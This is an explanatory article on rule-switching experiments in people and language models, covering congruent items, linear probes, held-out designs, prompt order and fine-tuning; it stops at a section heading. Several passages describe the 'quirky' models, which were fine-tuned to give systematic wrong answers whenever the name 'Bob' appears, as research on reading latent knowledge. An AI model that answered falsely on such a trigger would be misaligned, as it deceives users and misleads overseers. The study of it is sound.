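# Experiments that give the same input different labels by switching the rule

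## What it means to give one input two labels

In a rule-switching experiment, the experimenter changes the rule for judging inputs, so the same input has different correct answers at different times. Psychologists run these experiments on people, neuroscientists run them while recording brain activity, and machine-learning researchers run them on language models, which are neural networks that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. The purpose is to find out what an answer is based on. A child who answers "yes" to "Is a mouse an animal?" may know what an animal is, or may only have learned that "yes" goes with "mouse". Asking a different question about the same mouse might show which is true, while repeating the original question would not.

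The design comes equally from card sorting and task switching. In card sorting, people sort cards by a feature such as colour or shape and must work out from feedback alone that the experimenter has changed the correct feature. In task switching, a signal on each trial tells people which of several judgements to make.

### Why one label per item is not enough

An ordinary labelled dataset is a list of items for a system to judge, such as words, pictures, cards or questions, each with one correct answer, called its label. Suppose the list holds a thousand nouns, each labelled by whether it names an animal. One system works out every answer from what animals have in common, and another stores each noun with its answer. Both score 100%, and further testing on the same list won't distinguish them. New nouns help a little, because the second system has no stored answers for them. But a system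 that sorts animals from everything else no matter what question it is asked will also pass that test.

A language model may prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair because it has something like a rule of grammar, or because it has memorised common wordings. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026), a study of German definite articles, notes that good scores on large grammar benchmarks do not distinguish between these explanations.

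In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) deliberately created this problem in small networks trained to continue patterns of tokens, the units of text that a language model works with. For example, with ordinary words in place of their arbitrary tokens, a network that sees "cup hat cup" should continue "pen dog" with "pen" (the pattern ABA), and one that sees "cup hat hat" should continue it with "dog" (ABB). In one version of the training data, each token appeared only in the A role or only in the B role, so a network could do well just by learning each token's role. Those networks scored near the ceiling on new problems of the same sort. When Li and Webb then swapped the roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while networks with a much larger vocabulary still answered correctly. The two groups' scores before the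 swap did not reveal this difference. A rule-switching experiment changes the rule applied to the same items, rather than the tokens' roles in the same patterns, but both tests work by breaking a link that held throughout training.

### Four words and two rules

A rule is a mapping from items to labels. For example, the words "horse", "spoon", "mouse" (the animal) and "wardrobe" can be labeled under two rules. The animal rule labels each word by the answer to "Is it an animal?", and the size rule by the answer to "Is it bigger than a shoebox?"

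| Item | Animal rule | Size rule |
|---|---|---|
| horse | yes | yes |
| spoon | no | no |
| mouse | yes | no |
| wardrobe | no | yes |

Horse and spoon are congruent items because they have the same label under both rules. Mouse and wardrobe are incongruent because their labels change with the rule. If someone practises the animal rule for a week and keeps using it after being told that the size rule now applies, she will still label horse and spoon correctly. Only her errors on mouse and wardrobe will show that she hasn't switched rules.

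An average can easily hide this. Over all eight pairings of word and rule, she gets four out of four right under the animal rule and two out of four under the size rule. Her average is 75%, which looks like someone following both rules with an occasional slip. On the incongruent words alone, she scores 100% under the animal rule and 0% under the size rule, which shows that she applies the animal rule whichever rule is in force.

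Researchers have run experiments close to this example. Crittenden, Mitchell and Duncan (2015), in *Recruitment of the default mode network during a demanding act*, scanned the brains of 18 volunteers who, among other tasks, judged pictures by one of two questions, "living?" or "bigger than a shoebox?". A coloured border around the picture told them which question to answer. The correct answer was "yes" to both questions for some pictures, to only one for others and to neither for the rest, so the volunteers had to keep the right rule in mind throughout. *A cognitive neurogenetic approach to uncovering the structure of executive functions* describes a version with words. The word "animacy" or "size" appeared for 150 milliseconds, followed by a noun to sort as living or nonliving, or as larger or smaller than a "shoe case".

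The border and the flashed word are cues. A cue is anything that indicates which rule is in force, such as a word, a symbol, a name or feedback on the last answer. The rule in force is called the active rule. A cue is distinct from the rule it signals, and the same cue can signal different rules. A red border meant the size question in the experiment by Crittenden and colleagues, while Zhou, Duncan and Mitchell (2025), in *Default mode network activation at task switches reflects mental task-set structure*, used a red frame for "Is it living?" Red has no inherent connection to either question. The link is learned through instruction and practice, as Berger, Kunde and Kiefer (2022), in *Task cue influences on lexical decision performance and masked semantic priming effects*, point out for task cues in general. A system could therefore react to the colour without applying any rule.

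Zhou and colleagues also reversed the size question to "Does it fit into a shoebox?", which swaps "yes" and "no" under the size rule. With that wording, "horse" (living, does not fit) and "spoon" become incongruent, while "mouse" and "wardrobe" become congruent. *Exploring the ERP trace of task-set control* describes a similar case with numerals, where the left key means "smaller than five" in one task and "odd" in the other. The numeral 1 is then congruent and 2 is incongruent, but swapping the keys for odd and even makes 1 incongruent and 2 congruent. Congruence depends on the item, the two rules and the way of answering, so it needs to be worked out again whenever the wording or the keys change.

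The active answer is an item's label under the active rule. The usual answer is its label under the rule that the system learned first or practised most. For a language model, the usual answer can reflect meanings learned in pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text. If the system has practised the animal rule most, the usual answer for mouse is "yes", whichever rule is active.

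All of this depends on crossing, which means pairing every rule with every item. *Modeling Task Effects on Meaning Representation in the Brain* (Toneva, Stretcu and colleagues, 2020) uses recordings of people answering 20 questions about each of 60 nouns, 1,200 pairings in all. If an experimenter instead showed horse and wardrobe only under the animal rule, and spoon and mouse only under the size rule, each word would have only one label, and memorizing four answers would be enough for a perfect score.

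Even when every cue is paired with every word, a system could store eight answers, one for each combination, and look them up without ever applying a rule. The psychologists Logan and Bundesen proposed that people do something like this in task switching. *On the Assimilation of Instructions* replies that such strategies are highly artificial and that people quickly give them up for a hierarchical one, in which they select the task first and then the response. That may be right about people, but a neural network has room to store a great many combinations, so it could still be using lookup. A safer check is to test the system on an item it has not yet met under the new rule. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used this check with both people and language models. They reversed the correct responses to four nonsense words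 without warning, then looked for correct responses to words that had not yet come up since the reversal.

### Internal states and probes

These experiments measure a system's internal states as well as its behaviour. An internal state is the activity that a researcher records while the system processes an item. Toneva and colleagues used readings from 306 magnetic sensors around the head and averaged them over windows of 25 milliseconds. In a language model, the internal state is usually an activation vector, the list of numbers that one layer of the network computes at one position in the text (768 numbers in Li and Webb's standard networks).

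*From Associations to Activations* (2026) writes this vector as h_ℓ(w, c), the state of word w at layer ℓ in context c, where c is the full text the model receives. In rule switching, the cue is part of c, so the vector for "mouse" after the animal question can differ from the vector for "mouse" after the size question. In most current language models, the state at a word depends only on that word and the text before it, so the cue has to come before the word, or the researcher has to read the state at a later position.

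To find out what a vector carries, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the internal state as input and predicts some property. A linear probe has the form

ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where h is the activation vector, W and b are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction ŷ. If the probe does well, the information is present in the state; if it does badly, either the information is missing or the probe is too weak to extract it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

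If each item has only one label, the problem with the thousand nouns returns. A probe trained to tell "yes" from "no" on states recorded under the animal rule may have found the answer the system computed, or it may have learned which vectors belong to which words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how a part-of-speech probe can link the word "walk" to the label "verb" without using the word's role in the sentence. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well a probe can learn such links by assigning each word a random part of speech. A linear probe still got 71.2% of these meaningless labels right, compared with 97.2% of the real ones.

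### Four things a state might carry

When a system that has practised the animal rule judges "mouse" under the size rule, its state might carry the item (mouse), the usual answer (yes), the active rule (size) or the active answer (no). It helps to list these possibilities before training any probe because, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) stresses, the researcher has to choose the property in advance. A researcher who probes only for the active answer won't find out whether the state also carries the usual one.

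Under the animal rule alone the list collapses. The active rule never varies, the usual and active answers agree on every word, and the word fixes both. With two rules it opens up again, and comparing pairs of states begins to isolate the candidates:

| Pair of states | Item | Usual answer | Active rule | Active answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse and mouse, both under the animal rule | differs | same | same | same |
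| horse under each rule | same | same | differs | same |
| mouse under each rule | same | same | differs | differs |
| horse and mouse, both under the size rule | differs | same | same | differs |
| mouse and spoon, both under the size rule | differs | differs | same | same |

The answer for horse is "yes" under both rules, so if the state for horse changes between them, the change must come from the rule or the wording of the cue. Under the size rule, a probe for "yes" and "no" is following the active answer if it groups mouse with spoon, and the usual answer if it groups mouse with horse.

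The experimenter can vary only the item and the rule. The item determines the usual answer, and the item and rule together determine the active answer, so no row in the table can change the usual answer while keeping the same item. As a result, a probe that reads "yes" from the state for mouse under the size rule may have detected a leaning towards the wrong answer, or only the fact that mice are animals, which a system can retain while it judges size.

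A system's state can represent both the rule and the item, since a list of several hundred numbers has room for all four candidates at once. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a narrow task) to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". A probe trained only on the Alice prompts could be detecting either the correct answer or the model's coming output, because the two are the same on those prompts. They differ on the Bob prompts, where the correct answer could usually still be read from the middle layers while the model gave the wrong one, so the state held the correct answer alongside whatever produced the error.

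The useful questions are what information is present, where it is, and what drives the output. In a language model, "where" mostly means which layer. Zeng and Wang could read the identity of the nonsense word from the lower layers, and found the clearest general signal of the current mapping in the middle and higher layers. Li and Webb found the role of a token in the early layers of their small networks and the correct answer in the later ones. No probe could have shown this difference under one pattern alone, since "within a single rule the two labels coincide". In a brain, researchers can also ask when information appears. Toneva and colleagues predicted brain activity better when they took into account the question participants were asked, but mainly from about 475 milliseconds after the word appeared.

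Showing what drives the output is harder, because a system can carry information that it never uses. A researcher can test whether the system uses the information by changing its internal state and seeing how the answer changes. Li and Webb did this by subtracting the average vector for one pattern and adding the average vector for the other, without changing the input. Networks with a vocabulary of 500 tokens or more then gave the other pattern's answer nearly every time. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens did so in only 5% of cases, although they too had reached 95% accuracy on the task.

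## Building the table of rules and items

Four words and two rules are enough to explain the design, but running the experiment requires a larger table. To build it, the experimenter first has to decide how often the two rules should disagree, because this determines what a system scores if it ignores the switch.

### Partial disagreement or full reversal

Two rules about different attributes, such as being an animal and being bigger than a shoebox, give some items the same label and others different labels. Fully reversing a rule, such as from "Is it bigger than a shoebox?" to "Is it smaller than a shoebox?", changes the label of every item.

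Let c be the proportion of congruent items. A system that is stuck on the first rule gets every congruent item right under the second rule and every incongruent item wrong, so its accuracy is

c × 100% + (1 − c) × 0% = c × 100%.

If the four types of item (yes–yes, no–no, yes–no and no–yes) are equally frequent, c is 0.5 and the stuck system scores 50%. If switching the rule reverses every label, c is 0 and the stuck system scores 0%.

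| System | New attribute, all items | Congruent items only | Incongruent items only | Full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the active rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stuck on the first rule | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With a full reversal, the total score is enough to distinguish a stuck system from a guessing one. When the rules concern different attributes and half the items are congruent, both systems get the same total, so the experimenter has to score congruent and incongruent items separately. The proportion of congruent items also affects the total. If 80% of the items are congruent, a stuck system scores 80% and looks competent. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice prompts, tested them on Bob prompts, and counted only the questions on which the two rules disagree.

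The proportion of congruent items can change behaviour as well as scores. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that may spell a different colour. In *Stimulus–response bindings in priming*, a review of how people learn to link items with responses, Henson, Eckstein and colleagues (2014) note that people have more trouble with incongruent words when they appear among many congruent ones.

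A full reversal has a serious drawback for studying internal states. The second label is always the opposite of the first, so a probe trained under the reversed rule may have found either the active answer or the opposite of the usual answer, and no item can separate the two. When each rule gives "yes" for half of the items, the correlation between the usual and the active answer under the second rule is 2c − 1. This is −1 for a full reversal and 0 when the four types are equally frequent. When the correlation is 0, half of the animals are bigger than a shoebox and so are half of the other things, so the usual answer doesn't help predict the active one.

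Horner and Henson (2008), in *Priming, response learning and repetition suppression*, used both kinds of rule change. They selected 240 pictures of everyday objects, with equal numbers of big man-made, big natural, small man-made and small natural objects. Volunteers first judged whether each object was bigger than a shoebox. They then saw the pictures again, mixed with new ones, and answered the same question, the reversed question ("smaller than a shoebox?") or a question about another attribute ("man-made?"). Priming, the speed-up on pictures already judged, was smaller among 12 volunteers for the man-made question than for either size question. A reversed question evidently lets people reuse part of their earlier judgement, so it is a weaker test of whether they can set the old rule aside.

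### Words with meanings and invented words

The word "mouse" has a usual answer to the animal question before the experiment begins, while an invented word such as "baf" has none until the experimenter teaches one.

Meaningful words are therefore the right choice for testing whether a rule can override something the system already knows. They also let the experimenter test directly whether a rule extends to new items. Someone who understands the size question can answer it for "badger" the first time the word appears, because she knows how big badgers are. But the experimenter doesn't control how strong the usual answer is. It may be much stronger for "horse" than for "sponge", which can mean a household object or a sea animal.

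Invented words are better for studying how a system learns a mapping from scratch and then revises it, because the experimenter knows exactly how often the system has seen each word with each answer. Zeng and Wang drew four new nonsense words for every session, so nothing learned in one session could help in the next. But an invented word has no size or species from which a system could work out its label under a new rule. The system can work out the label only if the new rule has a known relation to the old one, and a full reversal is the simplest such relation. Experiments with invented words therefore tend to need a full reversal, while meaningful words allow rules that disagree on only some items.

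Real words with arbitrary labels fall in between. In *On the Assimilation of Instructions*, for example, people were told to press left for "cart" and right for "bike", then were given new nouns for the next short run of trials. The words were familiar, but their meanings were unrelated to the correct key.

Meaningful words also differ in ways unrelated to either rule. If the animals in the list have shorter names than the objects, a probe for "animal" could succeed by detecting short words. *Automaticity and Flexibility of S–R Retrieval During Priming* (Tobin and Race, 2017) used 320 nouns, divided equally among four types (natural or man-made, and smaller or larger than a shoebox), and matched its conditions for average word length and frequency.

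### The form of the answer

A system that answers by pressing a key or producing a word can come to associate an item with that response. Henson and colleagues conclude that people form such links at three levels at once: the movement (pressing with the right index finger), the decision ("yes") and the category ("bigger"). A single pairing can be enough. In one experiment they describe, people pressed a key in response to pictures they had seen before. They were fastest if they had also pressed a key the first time, slower if they had said "yes" or "no" aloud, and slowest if they had named the object. This suggests that the link was partly to the movement and partly to the decision.

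These links can persist after the rule changes. Tobin and Race's 40 participants judged some nouns three times under one cue, either "SMALLER?" or "NATURAL?", and later judged half of them under the other cue. They responded faster than to new nouns when the correct answer was the same under both rules, and more slowly when it was different. The "yes" and "no" keys stayed the same throughout, so Tobin and Race could not tell whether people had linked the noun to a finger movement or to the word "yes".

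The same ambiguity affects probes. If "yes" always means the right-hand key, a probe for the active answer could be detecting preparation to move the right hand. In a language model that always answers "yes" or "no", the probe could be detecting the word the model is about to produce. Using two answer formats solves this problem. In one, A means "yes" and B means "no", and the other swaps these meanings. Each item appears under each rule in both formats, so the active answer no longer predicts the letter.

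The formats should vary independently of the rules. Suppose the system answers the animal question with "living" or "nonliving" and the size question with "larger" or "smaller". A probe could then identify the active rule perfectly from the available answer words, even if the system had not applied the rule. Using a different pair of keys for each rule creates the same problem.

Experimenters can easily give a language model both formats in separate prompts. For people, constantly changing the keys adds another rule to remember, so experimenters often keep the assignment fixed for each person and vary it between people. *On the Assimilation of Instructions* did this with the left and right keys. This stops a general preference for one hand from distorting the group average. It doesn't help with a probe trained on one person's brain activity, because that person always uses the same hand for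 a given decision. Swapping the keys between blocks of trials is better in that case.

### How many items, and which to hold back

With few items, people can memorise the answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Target-Response Associations Can Produce Response-Congruency Effects Without Task-Switching Costs*, gave 24 students eight figures, each a black or white circle or hexagon with a distinctive detail. Four figures appeared only in a colour task and the other four only in a shape task, so each had a single correct key. At first, the students heard nothing about the tasks and memorised which key went with which figure. They reported using the details, such as pressing left for the figure that looked like a Mercedes-Benz logo.

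Even so, people who did not know the rules took 39 milliseconds longer to respond to shapes that would have been incongruent under the two rules, perhaps because they had passively learned which colours and shapes usually went with which key. A slower response to incongruent items can therefore look like evidence that someone is applying one rule while another interferes, even when that person does not know the rules.

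A longer list discourages people from memorising the items, but it won't stop a neural network from doing so. The stronger safeguard is to hold some items back, so that neither the probe nor any fine-tuning run sees them before the final test. Zeng and Wang used separate pools of nonsense words for fine-tuning, for checking progress during training and for evaluation. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned their models on one set of questions, trained probes on a second and reported results on a third.

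The experimenter should hold out whole words rather than single trials, so that every appearance of a held-out word, under both rules and in both formats, is in the test set. If "mouse" under the animal rule is in the training set and "mouse" under the size rule is in the test set, the probe has already learned something about the vector for "mouse". The held-out words should also include equal numbers of the four types, or the proportion of congruent items will differ between the training and test sets.

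The held-out set needs enough incongruent words to rule out luck. With five, a system that guesses once for each word gets all of them right about 3% of the time (1 in 32). With ten, it gets at least nine right about 1% of the time (11 in 1,024). Decisions such as which layer to probe should be based on the other words, because someone who tries 30 layers on the held-out words and reports the best one has used those words to choose the probe.

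### A second rule or a bare negation

The simplest way to make a second rule is to tell the system to give the opposite answer. But the system can follow this instruction by working out the usual answer and flipping it. If a probe then finds the usual answer in the system's internal state, that answer may be a necessary step towards the correct response rather than a leftover from the old rule.

People seem to process negated instructions in roughly this way. In *Implementation and recognition of novel negatively instructed stimulus-response rules*, Baumann and Ruge (2025) cite recordings of motor cortex activity in people who saw commands such as "not right". The activity first shifted towards the forbidden response, without reaching the level that would trigger a movement, and then towards the correct one. They also cite a finger-tracking study in which people were still drawn towards the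 negated response after extensive practice. In an experiment in *Can We Prepare to Negate?*, people made more errors after negated commands, for example by pressing left when told "not left". This increase did not appear when pictures replaced the words, so part of the difficulty may come from the language of negation.

A rule about another attribute avoids the problem, because judging a mouse's size doesn't require deciding whether it is an animal. The system may still compute whether the mouse is an animal, and finding that it does would be informative. Similarly, when Mallen and colleagues trained their models to give false answers under the name "Bob", they based those answers on plausible mistakes rather than on negating the truth.

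People can answer even a positively worded question by flipping a remembered judgment. "Smaller than a shoebox?" contains no "not", but *No effect of hippocampal lesions on stimulus-response bindings* points out that someone who remembers judging a monkey "bigger" can use that memory to answer "no". The paper's experiment instead kept the question "Is it bigger than X?" and changed X. If X changes from a shoebox to a car, the answer for a monkey changes from "yes" to "no", its category from "bigger" to "smaller", and the correct key changes too.

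Changing X from a shoebox to a car leaves out one of the four item types, because no object is smaller than a shoebox and bigger than a car. Every incongruent item is therefore bigger than a shoebox and smaller than a car, so its label changes from "yes" to "no". A system that said "no" to everything whenever the word "car" appeared would get all of these items right.

A bare negation is still useful when the experiment is about negation itself, or when the items are invented words with no second attribute to ask about. It gives each item a single label only if there are two possible answers. Baumann and Ruge gave their participants three keys, so an instruction not to press the middle one left two acceptable responses.

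### A complete design

For a study of internal states, these considerations favour meaningful words, two answer formats, and two rules about different attributes. Suppose the study uses 80 nouns, 20 of each type. Holding back five of each type leaves 60 words for training probes or fine-tuning and 20 for the final test. In format 1, A means "yes" and B means "no"; format 2 swaps them. The entries below give the correct letter in each cell.

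| Type of word (example) | Training + held out | Animal rule, format 1 | Animal rule, format 2 | Size rule, format 1 | Size rule, format 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big animal (horse) | 15 + 5 | A | B | A | B |
| Small animal (mouse) | 15 + 5 | A | B | B | A |
| Big object (wardrobe) | 15 + 5 | B | A | A | B |
| Small object (spoon) | 15 + 5 | B | A | B | A |

The table has 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 cells with 20 words each, which makes 320 trials, with 240 for training and 80 for the final test. The correct answer is A in 40 trials of each column and B in the other 40, so a system that always chooses A scores 50% in every column. A system that always takes A to mean "yes" scores 100% in format 1 and 0% in format 2. A system that always applies the animal rule fails only in the mouse and wardrobe rows under the size rule. These three failures produce different patterns in the table, although the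 first two both average 50% overall.

The experimenter should check the labels before the experiment. Words like "tortoise" are poor choices because people may reasonably disagree about whether a tortoise is bigger than a shoebox. Horner and Henson used independent raters' judgements to sort their pictures. For the two size questions, they also compared each participant's later answers with their earlier ones, since someone can disagree with the raters and still apply the rule consistently.

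### Why 320 trials are not 320 independent measurements

The design produces 320 answers from only 80 words. If a language model wrongly treats a sponge as bigger than a shoebox, it will probably make the same mistake in both formats. Counting those errors as independent failures exaggerates the evidence, because they have the same cause.

A standard formula shows how much difference this makes to an overall average. If n words each provide m measurements, and the correlation between any two measurements of the same word is ρ, the data are worth about

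nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. For 80 words with four measurements each and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 320 / 2.5 = 128. With a correlation of 1, it is only 80. Running the same prompt again on a model that always gives the same output adds nothing, however many rows it adds to the spreadsheet.

The usual solution is to give words their own terms in the statistical model. For correct and incorrect answers, it could be

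log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁(rule) + b₂(congruence) + b₃(rule × congruence) + uᵢ + vᵢ(rule).

Here uᵢ is how easy word i is in general, and vᵢ is how much its difficulty changes with the rule. The model treats the words as a sample from a larger population, so its margins of error account for the somewhat different results another 80 nouns would have given. The coefficient to check for a stuck system is b₃, because such a system's accuracy drops under the second rule only on incongruent words. A simpler alternative to the model is to draw 80 words at random from the list, with repeats allowed and all four trials included for each word drawn, then recalculate the result, and to repeat this many times.

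Comparisons between rules are more precise than comparisons between types of word. Every word appears under both rules, so its general difficulty cancels out when the experimenter subtracts the score under one rule from the score under the other. But "mouse" is always incongruent in this table and "horse" is always congruent, so a difference between the two types might come from the particular words. Asking "Does it fit into a shoebox?" in part of the experiment would swap the two types, so each word could be compared with itself.

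When an experiment involves many people, the analysis needs terms for them too. Horner and Henson treated their 18 participants as a sample in this way when they analyzed brain activity, but they had no corresponding term for the pictures. They rotated the groups of pictures through the conditions from one participant to the next, so that no condition always got the easy ones. This protects the comparison between conditions, but it doesn't show how much the result would vary with a new set of pictures. Zeng and Wang dealt with repetition by treating a whole session as one observation when they compared internal states. Each session had up to 320 trials, all with the same four nonsense words.

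## Switching the rule by instruction, by context or by fine-tuning

A table can list the correct answer for each item under each rule, but the experimenter still has to get the system to apply one rule or the other. With a language model, the experimenter can state the rule in an instruction, convey it in context through labelled examples or feedback on earlier answers, or fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes any text.

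A model with fixed weights computes the same internal states and next-word probabilities whenever it receives the same prompt, so it can't apply different rules to identical prompts. To switch the rule while keeping the item the same, experimenters have to change either the rest of the prompt or the weights.

| Way of switching | Same under both rules | Different under each rule |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | weights, item | the sentence that states the rule |
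| Labelled examples | weights, item, example words | some of the examples' labels |
| Right/wrong feedback | weights, item | the feedback, and usually the model's earlier answers |
| Fine-tuning one model on both rules | weights, item | a keyword in the prompt |
| Fine-tuning two copies, one per rule | the whole prompt | weights |
| Fine-tuning on a rule, then on its reverse | the whole prompt | weights, before and after the second round |

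### Stating the rule or showing it

For the word "mouse" under the size rule, a prompt with an instruction could be:

> Is it bigger than a shoebox? Reply A for yes or B for no.
>
> Word: mouse
>
> Answer:

The correct answer is B. If the question changes to "Is it an animal?" and the rest of the prompt stays the same, the correct answer is A.

A prompt with labelled examples never mentions size:

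> horse: A
>
> beetle: B
>
> spoon: B
>
> wardrobe: A
>
> mouse:

The answer is again B. To switch to the animal rule, the experimenter relabels beetle as A and wardrobe as B, which makes A the correct answer for mouse. Horse and spoon are congruent, so they keep their labels, and a prompt containing only those two would fit both rules. Beetle and wardrobe with their original labels wouldn't be enough on their own either, because "Is it an object?" also gives B for beetle and A for wardrobe. Horse, labelled A, rules out that question. Even with good examples, a model may answer from the words' meanings when the labels contradict them. Experiments with flipped labels test for this.

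With feedback, the prompt records earlier answers and marks each one, as in "beetle: A (wrong)". When there are only two possible answers, "wrong" gives as much information as the correct label. But the model's own answers become part of the prompt, so a model that makes more mistakes under the size rule receives a different text under that rule. Its later states may differ for that reason. The experimenter can avoid this by writing the earlier answers herself and changing only the words "right" and "wrong".

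Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared two ways of getting the same answers from a model, instructions and examples, on about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. For each attention head, a component that carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, they took its average output during a task. They inserted that output into the model as it processed a prompt that gave no useful information about the task, and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. They then listed the 20 most effective heads for instructions and the 20 for examples. The two lists had only seven heads in common in Llama models with 3 billion parameters, and four in models with 8 billion.

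Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the method could have missed a shared representation elsewhere in the network. Still, an experimenter who states the animal rule and conveys the size rule by examples can't tell whether a difference in internal states comes from the rule or from the way the model received it. Both rules should be given in the same form, and a probe that works with instructions should be tested again before it is used with examples.

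### Rule first or item first

Most current language models use causal attention, so the state at a word depends only on that word and the text before it.

Suppose the prompt is "mouse. Is it bigger than a shoebox?" None of the tokens up to "mouse" depend on the rule, so the states at "mouse" are the same under both rules at every layer, and the rule can only affect later positions. If the question comes first, the states at "mouse" can differ.

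Placing the item before the rule lets the experimenter check the code. A probe at the item's position must then make the same prediction under both rules. The two rules give opposite answers for an incongruent word, so the probe is right under one rule and wrong under the other. Its accuracy for the active answer on incongruent words, averaged over the two rules, is therefore exactly 50%. Any other figure means the code has a mistake, such as reading the state one token too late.

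The order can also affect how well a model answers. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) gave 21 models multiple-choice reading questions in two arrangements. The models averaged 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came last, which was hardly better than with no passage. Models whose attention runs in both directions had almost no gap (0.02 percentage points). When Ok and Lee put the passage first but blocked attention from the options to the passage, accuracy fell to 42.5%, so the order mattered because it determined what the options' states could contain. The gap may be smaller for a one-line rule, since it was only six or seven points on the two datasets with the shortest passages. An experimenter who compares the two orders should still compare accuracy before comparing states.

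A model may also apply the rule by a different mechanism depending on whether the question comes before or after the input. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) studied a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as it picked, for example, the fruit from a list. When the question came after the list, a small set of attention heads held the rule at the last tokens of the prompt and used it to search the list. The researchers copied the vectors that guided this search from a prompt asking for a fruit into a prompt that had a different list and asked for a vehicle. The model then chose the fruit in the new list in 86% of cases. Disabling 79 of these heads, fewer than 2% of the total, cut accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, while disabling 79 random heads left it at 99.6%.

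When the question came before the list, copying these vectors had almost no effect. The model had apparently marked whether each item matched as it read the list. To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the items' states with states from runs with other questions, chosen so that only one item was the correct answer in the run its states came from. They also replaced the states at the end of the prompt with states from a run with yet another question. When they made this second replacement in the early or middle layers, the model chose the marked item, although it was not the answer to either the original question or the transplanted one. The same procedure had little influence when the question came after the list. Vectors from a question-first prompt still worked in about 40% of cases when the researchers inserted them into a question-last prompt, so the two mechanisms can operate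 together.

If the same holds for single words, putting the rule first is useful for testing whether the rule changes how the model represents the item, or whether the item's own state contains the active answer. Putting the item first is better for finding where the model holds the rule and how it applies a rule to a word it has already processed.

A third arrangement combines them by putting the input both before and after the rule, as in "mouse. Is it bigger than a shoebox? mouse." Only the state at the second "mouse" can depend on the rule. The repetition shouldn't hurt performance. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), repeating the whole prompt improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and reduced it in none. However, the state at the second "mouse" also differs from the state at the first because the word is repeated, so the useful comparison is between the state at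 the second "mouse" under the size rule and under the animal rule.

### One model with a keyword

Fine-tuning can teach one model both rules. Each training prompt begins with a keyword, such as "red" for the animal rule and "blue" for the size rule, and the model learns which answers go with each. The Alice and Bob models, for example, answered correctly or incorrectly depending on a name. After training, the experimenter can switch the rule by changing one word, without changing the weights. A researcher can therefore train a probe on the "red" prompts and test it on the "blue" ones in the same network.

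A model trained to switch rules may not have learned to do so, which is worth checking. Gros (2025), in *Small transformer architectures for task switching*, trained very small networks from scratch on sequences of numbers. Three control symbols switched the task between adding one to the last number, adding the last two numbers and copying the sequence backwards, and a fourth symbol modified the current task. A standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicted the next number correctly 45% of the time with all four symbols, and 80% of the time with only the first two tasks. Guessing would give about 6%. A modified design reached about 95%. These networks had only 240,000 to a few million parameters, so the low scores don't carry over to large language models, but they show that a network can score far above chance without switching reliably.

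### Two copies, one per rule

Alternatively, the experimenter can copy a model and fine-tune one copy on the animal rule and the other on the size rule. Both copies can then receive the same prompt, which removes any difference in the wording of the cue. But the copies are now different networks, and a probe trained on one may fail on the other because fine-tuning changed their states in ways unrelated to the rule.

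A probe gives each state h the score w·h + b and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. Suppose that the corresponding state in the other copy is h′ = Rh + d, where R is a rotation and d is a shift that is the same for every word. The score becomes

w·(Rh) + w·d + b.

The shift adds the constant w·d to every score, which doesn't change how the words rank but can push many of them across zero. Rotation makes the probe less aligned with the difference between "yes" and "no" words. If both groups of states form round clouds of equal spread and the rotation turns the direction between them by an angle θ, the probe keeps cos θ of the original separation, or 87% at 30 degrees.

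Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured both effects on probes for harmful requests. He trained each probe on one of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors of that model, the developer's chat model and a "distilled" model fine-tuned on text written by a stronger model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.03 on the main test set. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one.

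The cosine formula explains part of this. In the distilled Llama model, the rotation was 35 degrees and a newly trained probe reached an AUROC of 0.930. The formula predicts an AUROC of about 0.89 for the old probe, which measured 0.897. The fixed cut-off did worse. On a separate test set, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts in the base models, and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. A probe can therefore keep its AUROC while its accuracy falls, so both figures are needed. Two copies could also differ more from each other than from their base model. If each has rotated 30 degrees from the base, they may be up to 60 degrees apart, and cos 60° is only 0.5.

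Shifts that are the same for all inputs are common after training on a narrow task. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals on unrelated web text and averaged the difference in states over the first few tokens. Adding this average back while the model was writing made its output resemble the fine-tuning data. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the shift, but sometimes made the model learn the intended material less well.

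Three precautions help to separate these effects from the rule:

- Researchers should check that the probe works on new data from its own model before moving it. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) did this for probes of whether a model treats a statement as true, which reached an AUROC of 0.947 and 0.966 on held-out data in two models before the researchers applied them to fine-tuned versions.
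- If a probe for the active answer fails on congruent words in the second copy, a change of label can't be the reason.
- Training two copies on the same rule, with the examples in a different order, shows how much a probe loses when the rule hasn't changed. Only a loss beyond that amount is evidence about the rule.

### One rule, then its reverse

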